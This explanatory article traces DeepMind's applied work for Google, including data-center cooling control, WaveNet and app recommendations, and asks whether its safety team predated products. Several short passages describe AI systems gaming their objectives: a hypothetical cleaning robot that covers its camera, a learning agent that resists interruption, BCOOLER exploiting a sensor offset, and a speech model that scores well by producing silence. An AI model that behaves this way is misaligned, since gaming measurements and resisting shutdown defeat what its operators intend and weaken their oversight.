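# DeepMind's applied work for Google and the claim that its safety team came before any product

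## DeepMind, Google and the argument about which came first

DeepMind is an artificial intelligence laboratory in London owned by Alphabet, Google's parent company. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in 2010, and Google bought it in January 2014. It is best known for its research, especially AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. In the same years, its engineers built systems for Google's own services, and a small group of its researchers studied how advanced AI might go wrong and how to prevent it. Which effort began first is relevant to a wider disagreement about why AI companies pay for safety research.

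### The founding and the sale to Google

Hassabis and Legg met in 2009 at University College London, where Legg was a postdoctoral researcher. Suleyman was a childhood friend of Hassabis. According to TIME, the three started the company to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) and then apply it to humanity's problems. In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, an October 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Legg defined an AGI as a machine that can do the sorts of cognitive things people can typically do, and possibly more.

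That aim did not commit the company to any particular product, but DeepMind had commercial ideas before Google arrived. In January 2014 Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Google Acquires London-based AI Company DeepMind for $500m* listed simulations, e-commerce and games as its first commercial applications. E-Commerce Times printed almost the same words, which suggests that both outlets took them from one source, perhaps the company's own description. According to techyes' *Googles deepmind acquisition might be about search not robots*, the technology site Recode reported that DeepMind's earlier projects included a recommendation system for online shopping and "something to do with images". These reports are decent evidence of commercial intentions, and perhaps of prototypes, but much weaker evidence that anyone had bought anything.

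Google's intentions were commercial from the start, if Recode was right that the new staff would report to Jeff Dean, a senior figure in Google search. On the day of the purchase, Amir Efrati of The Information reported in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (2014) that Google had beaten a rival bidder for the company and would set up an ethics board, an unusual promise for such a sale. In the account techyes relays, DeepMind had demanded the board as a condition of the deal, and the board would write rules for how Google could use the technology.

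Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, later gave this account some support. In The Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?*, published in January 2017, he said that Google's offer had not been the best financially and that DeepMind accepted it partly because of the promised board, though he did not know the details of the negotiations. If he was right, the founders gave up money for a safeguard, which is better evidence of concern than a statement of principle. Suleyman was the founder who pressed Google hardest for the board, according to a LessWrong *Book review* of Sebastian Mallaby's history *The Infinity Machine*.

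It is unclear what the board then did. Hassabis said in January 2016 that it had convened and that its purpose for the time being was to educate its members. DeepMind refused to name them, and a year later The Guardian could not get the company to confirm that the board had officially met. Even an active board would not have been a research team. Stanford CIS's *More on DeepMind* quotes Patrick Lin, an ethicist at California Polytechnic State University, who thought such a board should merely raise issues that software designers might not consider.

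### The applied group

Inside Google, Suleyman led DeepMind's applied arm, which put the company's methods to use in working services rather than publishing research for its own sake. This work began early. In June 2015, according to Timelines' *Timeline of DeepMind*, a wiki chronology, he told a machine learning conference in London that DeepMind's deep learning tool was running in many environments, "particularly across Google in many of our production systems". Production systems are software that users or operations depend on, so he was claiming more than experiments. He was also promoting his own division, and he did not identify the systems in this remark.

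Some of DeepMind's applied work was outside Google. In September 2015 it agreed with the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, to develop an app, later known as Streams, that alerts hospital staff to urgent test results. DeepMind then appointed a panel of outside reviewers for its health projects. The panel first met in June 2016 and planned to meet four times a year and issue an annual public statement. Suleyman stressed that the reviewers would be unpaid and free to speak publicly. In this case the applied work came first and led DeepMind to set up oversight. But the panel dealt with a hospital service, and whether the technical safety team, the group around Legg that studied risks from advanced AI, came before any product is a separate question.

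### Reward, alignment and reliability

Three technical terms recur in any discussion of what that team did and how it differed from ordinary engineering.

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical reward. DeepMind's 2013 Atari program, for example, wasn't told the rules. It received the pixels on the screen, tried out moves, and came to favor the ones that raised its score. Learning without being told the rules makes the method powerful, but also awkward, because the designer controls the system's behavior only indirectly, through the reward.

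Alignment is getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend, especially where the goal is hard to write down. A cleaning robot rewarded whenever its camera shows no dirt might learn to cover the camera. It would be maximizing the reward its designer wrote, but it would still be misaligned. Jan Leike, who joined DeepMind in 2016, described his alignment research as the study of how to design or learn a good objective, how to give agents an incentive to act in people's interests, and how to avoid "degenerate solutions", meaning ways of scoring well that nobody wanted. He called these problems "orthogonal to capability", since a more skilful robot would still cover its camera and would do so sooner.

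Reliability engineering means keeping a deployed system within stated limits, using monitoring, backups and human override. For example, an engineer might set a maximum temperature for a server hall, watch the sensors, and be ready to switch off the automatic controller if the hall gets too hot. She can do this without asking whether the controller has the right goal.

Applied work and safety research can involve the same device. An off switch is standard equipment in a factory, but it is also a research problem when a machine learns from reward, because the machine may learn to avoid being stopped if it loses reward each time somebody stops it. The topic alone therefore does not show whether a paper about off switches was written with a working machine in mind or a hypothetical future one.

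### The commercial-demand explanation and the reply to it

The commercial-demand explanation is that AI companies fund safety research because their products depend on models that behave as users and owners want. A company loses customers if its chatbot ignores instructions or invents facts, so it has a business reason to fund alignment work, whatever its managers believe about catastrophe. If this were the only reason, safety teams would appear once a company had something to sell, grow with its sales, and spend most of their time on faults that customers notice.

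DeepMind looks like a counterexample. It employed people to work on AI safety years before it helped to build a chatbot for the public, so the needs of such a product can hardly have created their jobs. Legg came close to making this argument in his conversation with Patel, when he said that DeepMind was the first AGI company and that "we always had an AGI safety group". But he was answering a question about whether DeepMind had done more for safety or for the progress of AI in general, and he did not mention products.

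Some reasons to start safety work early had nothing to do with customers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) that a highly capable AI could destroy humanity in pursuit of a simple goal. He told The Guardian that an organization that aims to "solve intelligence" ought to think about what success would mean, and that it was better to study the problem in advance than to leave it for the night before the exam.

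If the reply's dates are right, demand from existing customers did not create the team. Commercial need could still have influenced the team's later growth or its choice of problems. Expected products could also have been a motive, since a laboratory that hopes to build AGI and profit from it has a business reason from its first day to want a controllable AGI. If a system for cooling servers was instead in use before the safety team existed, it might still have given no one a reason to set the team up. To establish why the team was created, one would need to know who asked for it and what they wanted from it.

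### When the safety team began

Legg told Patel that he had worried about AGI safety since well before DeepMind. In *System Two Safety*, a talk from December 2023, he said he had been interested in it for "20 years or something". By his account, building a safety team was slow because it was very hard to recruit for the subject. He said DeepMind made its first safety hire "back in 2013 or so". The hire had already published on AGI safety but would only work on it part-time, because he feared for his career if he gave up capabilities research altogether.

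This date is useful but uncertain, because it rests only on Legg's memory ten years later, and he named neither the man nor the month. It is also hard to reconcile with his claim that DeepMind "always" had a safety group, since the company was about three years old in 2013. Perhaps he counted himself as the group. TIME similarly describes Legg as having led the technical safety team since the founding, and in the first years that team can have been little more than Legg himself.

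The evidence of safety research at DeepMind is firmer from 2016. In June, Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research center at Oxford that Bostrom directed, drew press attention with "Safely Interruptible Agents", a paper on how people can repeatedly interrupt certain learning agents without the agents learning from the interruptions. The institute's *Annual Review 2016* (2016) reports that researchers from the two organizations held weekly meetings and monthly seminars on technical AI safety, alternating between Oxford and London. This regular collaboration shows that safety research at DeepMind was by then more than one man's side project, whether or not the company had a formal team.

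The team came to public notice on 25 November 2016, when Business Insider's *DeepMind has hired AI safety experts to protect us from dangerous machines* (2016) reported, from LinkedIn and other sources, that Viktoriya Krakovna, Jan Leike and Pedro Ortega had joined DeepMind's AI safety group. Krakovna had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats to human survival, Leike was a research associate at Bostrom's institute, and Ortega had a doctorate in machine learning from Cambridge. Business Insider could not establish when the group had formed, and DeepMind did not immediately respond to its request for comment. The three evidently joined an existing group, so it had formed by late November 2016 at the latest. DeepMind's *2017* (2017), the company's review of that year, mentions "an established technical safety team" but also gives no founding date.

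### Which came first

The start of the applied work is also hard to date. On 20 July 2016, Google announced that DeepMind's technology had cut the energy it used for cooling data centers. eWeek's *Google Taps AI to Cut Energy Used to Cool Its Data Centers* (2016) reported that tests had run "over the past two years". That would put their start around the middle of 2014, a few months after Google bought DeepMind, although the phrase could also include trials that Google's own engineers ran without DeepMind.

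| Date | Commercial and applied work | Safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | | Legg is already worried about AGI safety |
| About 2013 | | A first safety researcher joins, part-time (Patel) |
| January 2014 | Press reports list simulations, e-commerce and games as first applications | Google agrees to set up an ethics board |
| About mid-2014 | Data-center tests begin (eWeek) | |
| June 2015 | Suleyman says DeepMind's tool runs in Google production systems | |
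| September 2015 | DeepMind and the Royal Free agree to develop a hospital app | |
| January 2016 | | Hassabis says the ethics board has convened |
| June 2016 | | Orseau and Armstrong's paper draws press attention |
| 20 July 2016 | Google announces the cooling results | |
| 25 November 2016 | | Business Insider reports three recruits to the safety group |

If safety work is dated from the founders' concerns, it came before everything else, since Legg's worries are older than the company. But concern alone is weak evidence for a claim about why a company pays researchers, which needs a date on which it paid one. The ethics board is stronger evidence. DeepMind secured the promise of a board when it was sold, before it had any known service running inside Google but after it had formed commercial plans of its own.

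If the safety team's start is dated by the first widely noticed paper, which Orseau and Armstrong published in June 2016, the applied work came first. By then Suleyman had been talking about production systems for a year, and the data-center tests may have been two years old. But this compares a publication date with dates when work was already under way. Orseau and Armstrong must have started some time before their paper appeared, just as the engineers had started well before Google's announcement. By publication date, the paper preceded the cooling news by about seven weeks.

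The safety team is the most important marker for the commercial-demand explanation, but its date is the least certain. The part-time researcher was hired in about 2013, before Google bought DeepMind or at the latest around the same time, so Google's data centers could not have influenced his hiring. The group that Krakovna, Leike and Ortega joined became publicly known only when applied work was well under way. Whether DeepMind had a safety team before it had applied work inside Google therefore depends largely on whether one part-time researcher, supported by Legg, counts as a team.

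## How DeepMind's software came to run Google's data-center cooling

Google's own engineers began testing machine learning in its data centers around 2014, and DeepMind joined them only in 2016. The two stages are easy to confuse because both used neural networks to predict how efficiently a building would run, and the Google engineer Jim Gao was behind both.

### Google's own model

A data center is a building full of servers, which turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. In a common design, the heat passes from the air around the servers to a loop of water, then to a second loop that carries it to cooling towers. Chillers, which are large refrigeration machines, provide some of the cooling when the weather is too warm for the towers alone. Operators decide how many pumps, towers and chillers to run. They also choose setpoints, which are target temperatures, pressures or speeds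 for local controllers. These choices interact. Letting the server hall run slightly warmer, for example, changes the load on the chillers, towers and pumps, as well as the efficiency of each machine. Standard engineering formulas are poor at predicting these effects.

Gao took up this problem in his "20 percent" time, which Google employees can spend on projects outside their official jobs. Joe Kava, who ran Google's data centers, announced the result in May 2014 in *Better data centers through machine learning*. Gao described the method in a white paper, *Machine Learning Applications for Data Center Optimization*. He trained a neural network on about two years of operating records, or 184,435 readings taken five minutes apart. Each reading had 19 inputs, such as the servers' electrical load, the number of chillers running, the pump speed and the weather. The network used these to predict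 the building's energy efficiency with an average error of about 0.4 percent.

That error is probably lower than it would have been for a season the network had never seen. Gao shuffled the readings before he set aside 30 percent of them for validation and testing, so most of the test readings were taken within a few minutes of a reading in the training data. But he also checked the model in working buildings. It predicted a small gain from running the cooling water 3°F warmer, and when the staff ran a plant that way for three weeks, they measured about that gain in the periods when the chillers were off. Another time, an electrical upgrade forced Google to move about 40 percent of a site's server traffic elsewhere for several days, and the staff used the model's simulations and their own experience to choose new cooling settings.

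Google was therefore using neural networks to guide cooling decisions before DeepMind was involved. Kava did not want the networks to make those decisions. "I still want our engineers to review the recommendations," he said in Data Center Knowledge's *Google Using Machine Learning to Boost Data Center Efficiency*.

### The advisory system of 2016

Gao approached DeepMind. In the Sequoia Capital podcast interview *Phaidra's Jim Gao on Building the Fourth Industrial Revolution with Reinforcement Learning*, he recalled watching AlphaGo play in 2016 and then emailing Suleyman under the subject line "Reinforcement learning plus data centers equals awesome?" Two weeks later Suleyman flew to California with a team from DeepMind. Gao has a commercial interest in the story because he now runs Phaidra, which sells such control systems, but his date fits what he wrote with Richard Evans in July 2016.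 In *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, Evans and Gao (2016) wrote that Google had begun applying machine learning two years earlier and that DeepMind's researchers had joined "over the past few months". Google's copy of the announcement, *DeepMind AI reduces energy used for cooling Google data centers by 40%* (2016), lists Evans as a research engineer at DeepMind and Gao as a data center engineer at Google.

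Google therefore ran most of the two years of tests that eWeek mentioned. DeepMind joined the cooling work in about the spring of 2016, well after its first part-time safety hire. The earliest evidence of its applied work inside Google is Suleyman's remark of June 2015. The request came from an engineer who wanted to save energy, and neither Gao's recollections nor the announcement suggests that anyone took up cooling to study safety.

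Thousands of sensors in Google's data centers had already been recording temperatures, power, pump speeds and setpoints. Evans and Gao used these records to train an ensemble, a group of neural networks that each make their own prediction. This ensemble predicted a data center's average future energy efficiency. Two more ensembles predicted its temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the engineers could rule out any recommendation likely to take the building past its operating limits.

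The patent *Optimizing Data Center Controls Using Neural Networks* (Evans, Gao and colleagues, 2020), which DeepMind filed in January 2017, gives the fullest public account of how such predictions become advice. It describes a search over combinations of settings, such as a cooling-tower setpoint of 68 degrees, a pump speed of 500 revolutions per minute and ten cooling units running. The software divides each continuous control into steps, so that a valve position between 0 and 1 becomes 0, 0.05, 0.1 and so on, and then lists the possible combinations. It discards those that the temperature and pressure networks predict will break a limit, and the efficiency networks score the rest.

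The networks in the ensemble will disagree, because each has learned from a different sample of the records, and the software uses their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Let *m* be the average of their predictions for one combination, where lower means more efficient, and *s* the standard deviation, which measures how far the predictions spread. In its cautious mode, the software picks the combination with the lowest value of

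*m* + λ*s*,

where λ is a constant that fixes how heavily uncertainty counts. Suppose that λ is 1 and that one combination has an average of 1.100 and a spread of 0.002, while another has an average of 1.098 and a spread of 0.010. The first scores 1.102 and the second 1.108, so the software prefers the first, even though the second looks slightly better on average. In its exploratory mode it subtracts λ*s* instead and picks the second, in order to learn more about it. A patent covers many possible versions of an invention, so this one does not establish which options DeepMind used in Google's buildings.

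It is debatable whether this was reinforcement learning. Gao calls it that, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as a confirmed case, because no public primary source establishes that the controller used reinforcement learning rather than predictive control. In predictive control, software uses a model to forecast the effect of each possible action and chooses the action with the best forecast. The 2016 system looks closest to that, since it learned mainly from old records and then searched for the best settings. If it also tried settings whose effects were uncertain and retrained on the results, as the patent allows, it also learned partly by trial and error. The distinction affects how far the cooling work resembled the problems that DeepMind's safety researchers studied, many of which arise in reinforcement learning.

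According to Gao, the software in the pilot sent recommendations to experts, who reviewed them and entered them by hand. He remembers sitting with plant operators at a site in Iowa, looking at recommendations that seemed plainly wrong, and watching the energy use fall once they tried them. The Energyst, a trade publication, reported that Google's data-center engineers had been deeply skeptical of the project.

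### What the 40 percent figure measures

The announcement reported a 40 percent reduction in the energy used for cooling and a 15 percent reduction in "PUE overhead". PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the building's total energy use divided by the energy used by its computing equipment. A PUE of 1 would mean that all the energy went to that equipment. The overhead is the part above 1, which covers cooling, electrical losses and the building's other needs.

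Google's data centers had an average PUE of 1.12 in 2013, according to Gao's white paper. At that PUE, a data center with 100 megawatts (MW) of computing load draws 112 MW, of which 12 MW is overhead. A 15 percent cut reduces the overhead to 10.2 MW and the PUE to 1.102. This saves 1.8 MW, or about 1.6 percent of the building's total electricity use.

The 40 percent figure expresses the same saving as a share of cooling energy alone. If the whole 1.8 MW came out of cooling, then cooling fell from 4.5 MW to 2.7 MW, and the other 7.5 MW of overhead did not change. These megawatts are illustrative, because DeepMind did not publish the PUE of the site it tested.

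The Energyst reported that the system had "improved overall PUE by 15%", which is a common mistake. A 15 percent cut in a PUE of 1.12 would give 0.95, which is impossible because the whole building would be using less electricity than the computers inside it.

Gao put Google's electricity bill in the billions of dollars, and 1.6 percent of each billion is $16 million, so even a 1.6 percent saving gave Google a business reason to pay for the work. But the evidence for the 40 percent figure was thin. Evans and Gao wrote of cuts of "up to 40 percent" near the start of the announcement and made a different claim further down, that the system "consistently" achieved 40 percent. They supported both claims with a graph of one typical day at a live data center, which showed efficiency improving when the recommendations were switched on and worsening when they were switched off. The graph is fair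 evidence that the system had an effect, but it does not establish the size of the effect over a year or at other sites.

Evans and Gao promised to explain the method in a future publication. Two years later, Electronics Cooling (2018) noted that much of Google's data was still unpublished. In 2022, DeepMind's engineers were still citing a blog post for the data-center algorithm.

### Autonomous control in 2018

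The operators had learned from the recommendations, for example that it could be better to spread the cooling load over more machines, but carrying out the advice took too much effort. Gao recalls that they grew tired of checking their email every 15 minutes to find out what to do next. Suleyman and Kava decided to automate the process. Nobody on the team knew whether software in the cloud could run industrial machinery at all. Gao describes standing beside a chiller the size of a bus when a colleague started it from a laptop.

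DeepMind announced the result on 17 August 2018. By then Gao had changed employers, and Google's copy of the announcement, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018), lists him under DeepMind. DeepMind's version, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018), described a cycle that repeated every five minutes. The cloud software took a snapshot from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use. The software then chose the actions that would use the least energy while satisfying a set of safety constraints, and sent them to the data center. The local control system there checked the actions against its own limits before carrying them out.

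Gamble and Gao listed eight mechanisms to keep the system within bounds.

| Mechanism | What it does |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation | Removes actions in which the software has low confidence |
| Two-layer verification | Checks actions against the operators' constraints in the cloud, then against local constraints in the building |
| Continuous monitoring | Watches for violations of the safety constraints |
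| Automatic failover | Moves the system to a neutral state if it violates a constraint |
| Smooth transfer | Prevents sudden changes in the plant during a failover |
| Constant communication | Keeps the cloud software in contact with the physical equipment |
| Rules and heuristics | Run the plant when AI control ends |
| Human override | Lets an operator supersede any action at any time |

Most of these would suit any automatic factory controller, whether or not it used machine learning. Uncertainty estimation is the exception because it addresses a weakness of learned models, which can be badly wrong about conditions that are rare in their training data. Neither version of the announcement mentions DeepMind's technical safety team.

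DeepMind also confined the software to a narrower operating range than it might have used. Gamble and Gao acknowledged that this gave up some energy savings for the sake of safety and reliability, and they expected to widen the range as the technology matured.

The reported improvement was 12 percent when autonomous control began and about 30 percent nine months later. These figures measure something different from the 40 percent reported in 2016, so the lower numbers do not show that the automatic system was worse. The 2016 figure is a cut in the energy used for cooling, and the published evidence for it compared periods with the recommendations on and off. The 2018 figures compare efficiency under AI control with the historical level before it, measured in kilowatts per ton. This is the power a plant needs for each ton of cooling, where a ton is a rate of heat removal of about 3.5 kW. If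 a plant had needed 0.60 kW per ton, a 12 percent improvement would bring it to about 0.53 and a 30 percent improvement to 0.42. The measure adjusts for the amount of cooling delivered, so having more heat to remove in a given month does not in itself make the controller look worse. The historical level may also have included months in which operators were already following the software's advice, which would have given the new system a harder standard to beat.

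Gamble and Gao attributed the rise from 12 to 30 percent to more data, and the number of training examples did increase several times over. But the nine months also included a winter, and Dan Fuenffinger, one of the operators, said the software had learned to use winter conditions to produce colder water. Without a comparison that adjusted for the weather, nobody outside the project could tell how much of the improvement came from learning.

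### A separate Google project

In the same year, another group at Google used a learned controller to run the fans and water valves that cool the air on the server floor. Lazic, Lu and colleagues described the work in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (2018). They worked at Google Research and Google Cloud, and none of them gave DeepMind as an employer. They called their work "complementary" to DeepMind's, which dealt with the plant that chills the water.

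They used a simpler method. They let the controls vary at random for three hours, within a range that was safe according to past records and with a cap on how far any control could move at once. They fitted a linear model to the results to predict how fans and valves affect temperature and air pressure. The controller used this model to plan a sequence of actions, carried out only the first, and planned again 30 seconds later. In trials at a large data center, lasting about a day for each version, the method showed the potential to cut the cost of cooling the server floor by about 9 percent.

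Lazic and colleagues credited the earlier work on PUE to DeepMind, but they cited Gao's 2014 white paper, which he wrote while working on Google's data-center team, two years before DeepMind was involved. Google already had an interest in efficient cooling and people capable of working on it, and DeepMind extended that existing effort.

### Trials in commercial buildings

The most careful public test of DeepMind's cooling software took place outside Google. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes trials that DeepMind and Google ran with Trane Technologies, which provides building-management systems. One site was a chiller plant that served several buildings on a university campus, and the other was a complex with a shopping center, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

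The core algorithm was similar to the one in Google's data centers, so the paper is also good evidence of how the data-center system worked. The software, called BCOOLER, read 50 measurements every five minutes and chose values for 12 controls. It sampled up to 100,000 combinations that satisfied the fixed limits on the controls and used ten neural networks to predict the effect of each. It kept a combination only if

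*μ* + *ασ* ≤ *u*,

where *μ* is the average prediction for a measurement such as water temperature, *σ* is the spread of the predictions, *α* is a weight that the team set to 1, and *u* is the limit. With a limit of 45°F, a combination with a predicted temperature of 44.2°F and a spread of 0.5 would pass. If the spread were 1.0, the software would reject it, since the sum would be 45.2. It usually took whichever remaining option had the best energy forecast after a penalty for uncertainty. Five percent of the time, it tried a promising option that it was less sure about. The team retrained the networks every day on the new data.

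Luo and colleagues compared BCOOLER with Trane's rule-based controller by letting the two run each plant on alternate days for three months. They left out the two hours after each handover, so that one controller's effects would not count toward the other's results, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and similar demand for cooling. BCOOLER used about 9 percent less energy at the university and 13 percent less at the mixed-use complex. Engineers had tuned the old controller before the trial, so the savings over an ordinary plant might have been larger. But BCOOLER saved less in hot weather and under heavy load, and both trials ran between the warm and cool seasons, so a full year with a hot summer might have brought the average down.

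These results are smaller than the 30 and 40 percent that DeepMind reported for Google, but they're much easier to interpret because the paper describes what the software was compared with and how. They don't show that the earlier figures were exaggerated, since demand in a commercial building changes often with occupancy, while demand in a data center is fairly steady, and BCOOLER had to coordinate several chillers. Its savings also grew during the trial, as they had at Google. Luo and colleagues suggested three possible reasons: better predictions from more data, software fixes, and autumn weather that left more room to save. Any of these could also have contributed to the rise from 12 to 30 percent at Google.

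Writing down the limits was one of the hardest parts. The team ended up with 59 constraints on the controls and 24 on measurements such as temperature and flow. Facility managers could tell when something was wrong, but they had never had to list every rule in advance in a form that software could use. Some of the rules conflicted and left BCOOLER with no permissible action. Others were stricter than the managers needed, which became clear when the old controller did things that BCOOLER was forbidden to do. The engineers had to go back to Trane and relax those rules.

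The old controller had rarely varied its settings, so a network trained on its data could score well on accuracy without using them as inputs, and such a network is useless for choosing an action. The team found this fault by adjusting one control at a time in the model and checking whether the predicted energy use changed as engineers expected. They then trained the networks only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, although they had about ten times as much from the old controller.

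### What safety meant for the cooling systems

The goal of this work was to reduce energy use, or energy per ton of cooling, which engineers could read from a meter. Operators and facility managers set the limits. Safety therefore meant saving energy without crossing those limits, and returning control to the older rules if something went wrong. The "AI safety" appendix in Luo and colleagues' paper deals only with when BCOOLER had to hand back control of the plant. It had to do so if it broke a constraint by more than the tolerated amount, if it produced no action, or if people at either company were uneasy about its recommendations. Someone at Trane then had to flip a switch before it could resume.

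This is reliability engineering, and it was nearly enough here, because saving energy and keeping the building within its limits is almost everything the owners want from a controller. Staying within limits while still learning is also a research problem, called safe exploration, and DeepMind researchers used data-center cooling as an example in a paper on it.

One episode in the commercial trials came closer to the problem of alignment. The temperature sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45°F. BCOOLER learned that it could set the chiller to 47°F, because the main sensor would then read 45°F. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, which it was if the main sensor was accurate. But if the main sensor was reading 2°F too low, BCOOLER would have been sending out water at 47°F while the reading stayed within the limit.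 BCOOLER could not cover its sensor as the cleaning robot covers its camera, but it also relied on a measurement, and someone would have had to check the sensors to know whether the water was cold enough.

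## WaveNet and the other DeepMind systems that reached users

Google's customers had no direct contact with the cooling software, but they did use other DeepMind systems. After 4 October 2017, WaveNet, a neural network that generates speech, produced Google Assistant's voices in US English and Japanese. Other DeepMind systems recommended apps, adjusted phone screens and estimated arrival times. All these systems are a better test than cooling of whether DeepMind's applied work needed software that could infer what people wanted.

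### How WaveNet generates speech

In 2016 most computer speech was concatenative. Engineers recorded one speaker for many hours, and software joined short fragments of the recordings into new sentences. To change the emphasis or emotion, they had to record the speaker again. Parametric synthesis was more flexible because a model generated the sound from adjustable inputs, but it usually sounded less natural. DeepMind announced an alternative on 8 September 2016. *WaveNet* (van den Oord and Dieleman, 2016) described a network that produces the sound wave directly.

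Digital audio is a list of numbers, or samples, that give the height of the sound wave at successive instants. WaveNet's speech had 16,000 of them per second. For a recording *x* with *T* samples, the technical paper by van den Oord, Dieleman and colleagues (2016), also titled *WaveNet*, writes the probability of the whole recording as

*p*(*x*) = ∏ₜ₌₁ᵀ *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁).

The symbol ∏ means the terms are multiplied together, and each term is the probability of one sample given all the samples before it. The equation is true of any probability distribution, so the hard part is estimating the terms. WaveNet's network gives a probability to each of 256 possible values for the next sample. The software draws one value at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the audio, and runs the network again.

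In practice the network uses only a limited stretch of the past. Each layer combines two earlier points, and the gap between them doubles with each layer, from 1 sample to 512, so ten layers cover 1,024 samples. By repeating this pattern, the team extended the speech version's range to 240 milliseconds, or 3,840 samples. This range is long enough for the sounds within a word but too short for the intonation of a sentence, and WaveNet sometimes stressed the wrong words until the team supplied the pitch from a separate model.

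Other software converts a text into a sequence of speech sounds and linguistic features, which WaveNet turns into audio. When van den Oord and Dieleman trained the network without text, it produced babble that mixed real words with made-up ones.

Listeners rated the results for naturalness on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers trained all three methods on the same recordings, which makes the comparison fair.

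| Speech | US English | Mandarin Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Parametric | 3.67 | 3.79 |
| Concatenative | 3.86 | 3.47 |
| WaveNet | 4.21 | 4.08 |
| Human recording | 4.55 | 4.21 |

WaveNet closed about half the gap between the best older method and a human voice in English, and more than two-thirds of it in Mandarin.

### From research prototype to Google Assistant

WaveNet was far too slow for a conversation. During training, the network can process a whole recording at once because every sample is already known. When it generates speech, it must finish each sample before starting the next. Van den Oord, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Parallel WaveNet*, measured the original network's speed at 172 samples per second on one graphics processor. By then they had raised the sampling rate to 24,000 samples per second to improve sound quality, so one second of speech took about 140 seconds to generate.

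Their solution was a second network, the "student", which turns random noise into speech. In its simplest form, it computes each sample as

*x*ₜ = *z*ₜ · *s*(*z*₁, …, *z*ₜ₋₁) + *μ*(*z*₁, …, *z*ₜ₋₁),

where *z* is the noise, and *s* and *μ* are amounts by which the network stretches and shifts it. No sample depends on another finished sample. All the noise is available at the start, so the student can generate the beginning and end of a sentence at the same time.

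This design is slow to train on recordings, because the student would have to work through each recording one sample at a time to calculate its probability. An ordinary WaveNet can do that calculation for all the samples at once. The team therefore trained an ordinary WaveNet first and used it as a "teacher". The student generated some audio, the teacher calculated how probable it was, and the training procedure adjusted the student to reduce

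*D*(*P*ₛ ‖ *P*ₜ) = *H*(*P*ₛ, *P*ₜ) − *H*(*P*ₛ).

Here *P*ₛ and *P*ₜ are the probability distributions of the student and the teacher. The quantity *H*(*P*ₛ, *P*ₜ) is large when the student produces audio to which the teacher assigns a low probability, and *H*(*P*ₛ) measures how varied the student's audio is. The difference between them is zero only when the two distributions match. Van den Oord and colleagues named the method probability density distillation.

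Without the term for variety, the student would only have to produce the audio that the teacher rated most probable, which would be near silence. For example, the most probable value of a steady hiss at any instant is zero, so the most probable recording of a hiss is silent, although no real hiss sounds like that. Even with the full formula, the student could score well by producing whispered speech. The researchers therefore added a penalty for the wrong amount of energy at each frequency, another for bad pronunciation, and a third that reduced noise.

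Silence and whispering both score well on the formula although nobody wants them, which makes them small examples of what Leike called degenerate solutions. The engineers could hear the fault and change the formula before release, but alignment research is most concerned with faults that people would find hard to notice or correct.

The student generated more than 500,000 samples per second on the same type of processor, roughly 2,900 times as many as the original. Listeners gave the teacher and the student the same score, 4.41, and gave concatenative speech 4.19. On 4 October 2017, van den Oord and Walters announced in *WaveNet launches in the Google Assistant* that the faster model was generating the Assistant's US English and Japanese voices on every platform. They said it was 1,000 times faster than the original and took 50 milliseconds to create one second of speech.

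Their scores differed slightly from those in the later paper. The main English voice scored 4.347, compared with 4.186 for the best alternative and 4.667 for human speech. In both sets, the gain for this voice was smaller than in the 2016 tests, probably because the older method now also had more recordings and better sound quality to work with. A voice with only nine hours of recordings improved much more, from 3.418 to 3.966.

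In *High-fidelity speech synthesis with WaveNet* (2017), van den Oord, Li and Babuschkin wrote that fitting the model into Google Assistant took as much engineering as the research had, and they credited DeepMind's applied group and Google's speech team with that work. WaveNet went from research to product in a little over a year. DeepMind announced an ethics unit the same week WaveNet launched in the Assistant. Meyer (2017) noted the timing in *Here's Why Google's Assistant Sounds More Realistic Than Ever Before* but did not suggest that one had led to the other.

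In the Assistant, WaveNet only read the answers aloud. Other software interpreted the user's spoken request and decided what to answer, and WaveNet would have pronounced a wrong answer as naturally as a right one. DeepMind was therefore supplying part of a product that followed instructions without having to build the part that followed them.

### Recommendations and phone settings

DeepMind's work for Google Play, Google's app store, came closer to inferring what people wanted. It had begun by May 2018, when DeepMind's announcement of its first features for Android phones listed Play among its earlier projects (DeepMind, 2018). The fullest account is DeepMind's *Advanced machine learning helps Play Store users discover personalised apps* (2019). One model picks suitable candidates from more than a million apps. A second, which DeepMind calls a "user preference model", predicts how much the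 user will like each candidate. A third balances several goals, such as relevance and popularity, by maximizing one measure while keeping others within set limits.

The preference model learned from pairs of apps. If someone saw two apps together and installed only one, the model treated that one as more relevant to that person. Installs are only a rough sign from which to infer what a person wants, since people also install apps they soon regret.

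DeepMind's engineers also corrected for another weakness in the same data. The more often Google displays an app, the more installations it collects, and a model that learns from installations will then recommend it more. The engineers therefore gave more weight to apps that people often install after seeing them. Suppose that Google shows app A 10,000 times and gets 200 installations, and shows app B 1,000 times and gets 50. A has four times as many installations, although its installation rate is only 2 percent and B's is 5 percent. If the typical rate is 4 percent and the weight is an app's rate divided by the typical rate, A's installations count for 100 and B's for 62.5, which reduces A's lead to 1.6 to one. The correction accounts for how often Google displayed each app, but it does not measure whether users were glad to have installed it. DeepMind published no overall figure for the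 improvement. Its researchers also separately studied the feedback loop between recommendations and users' behavior.

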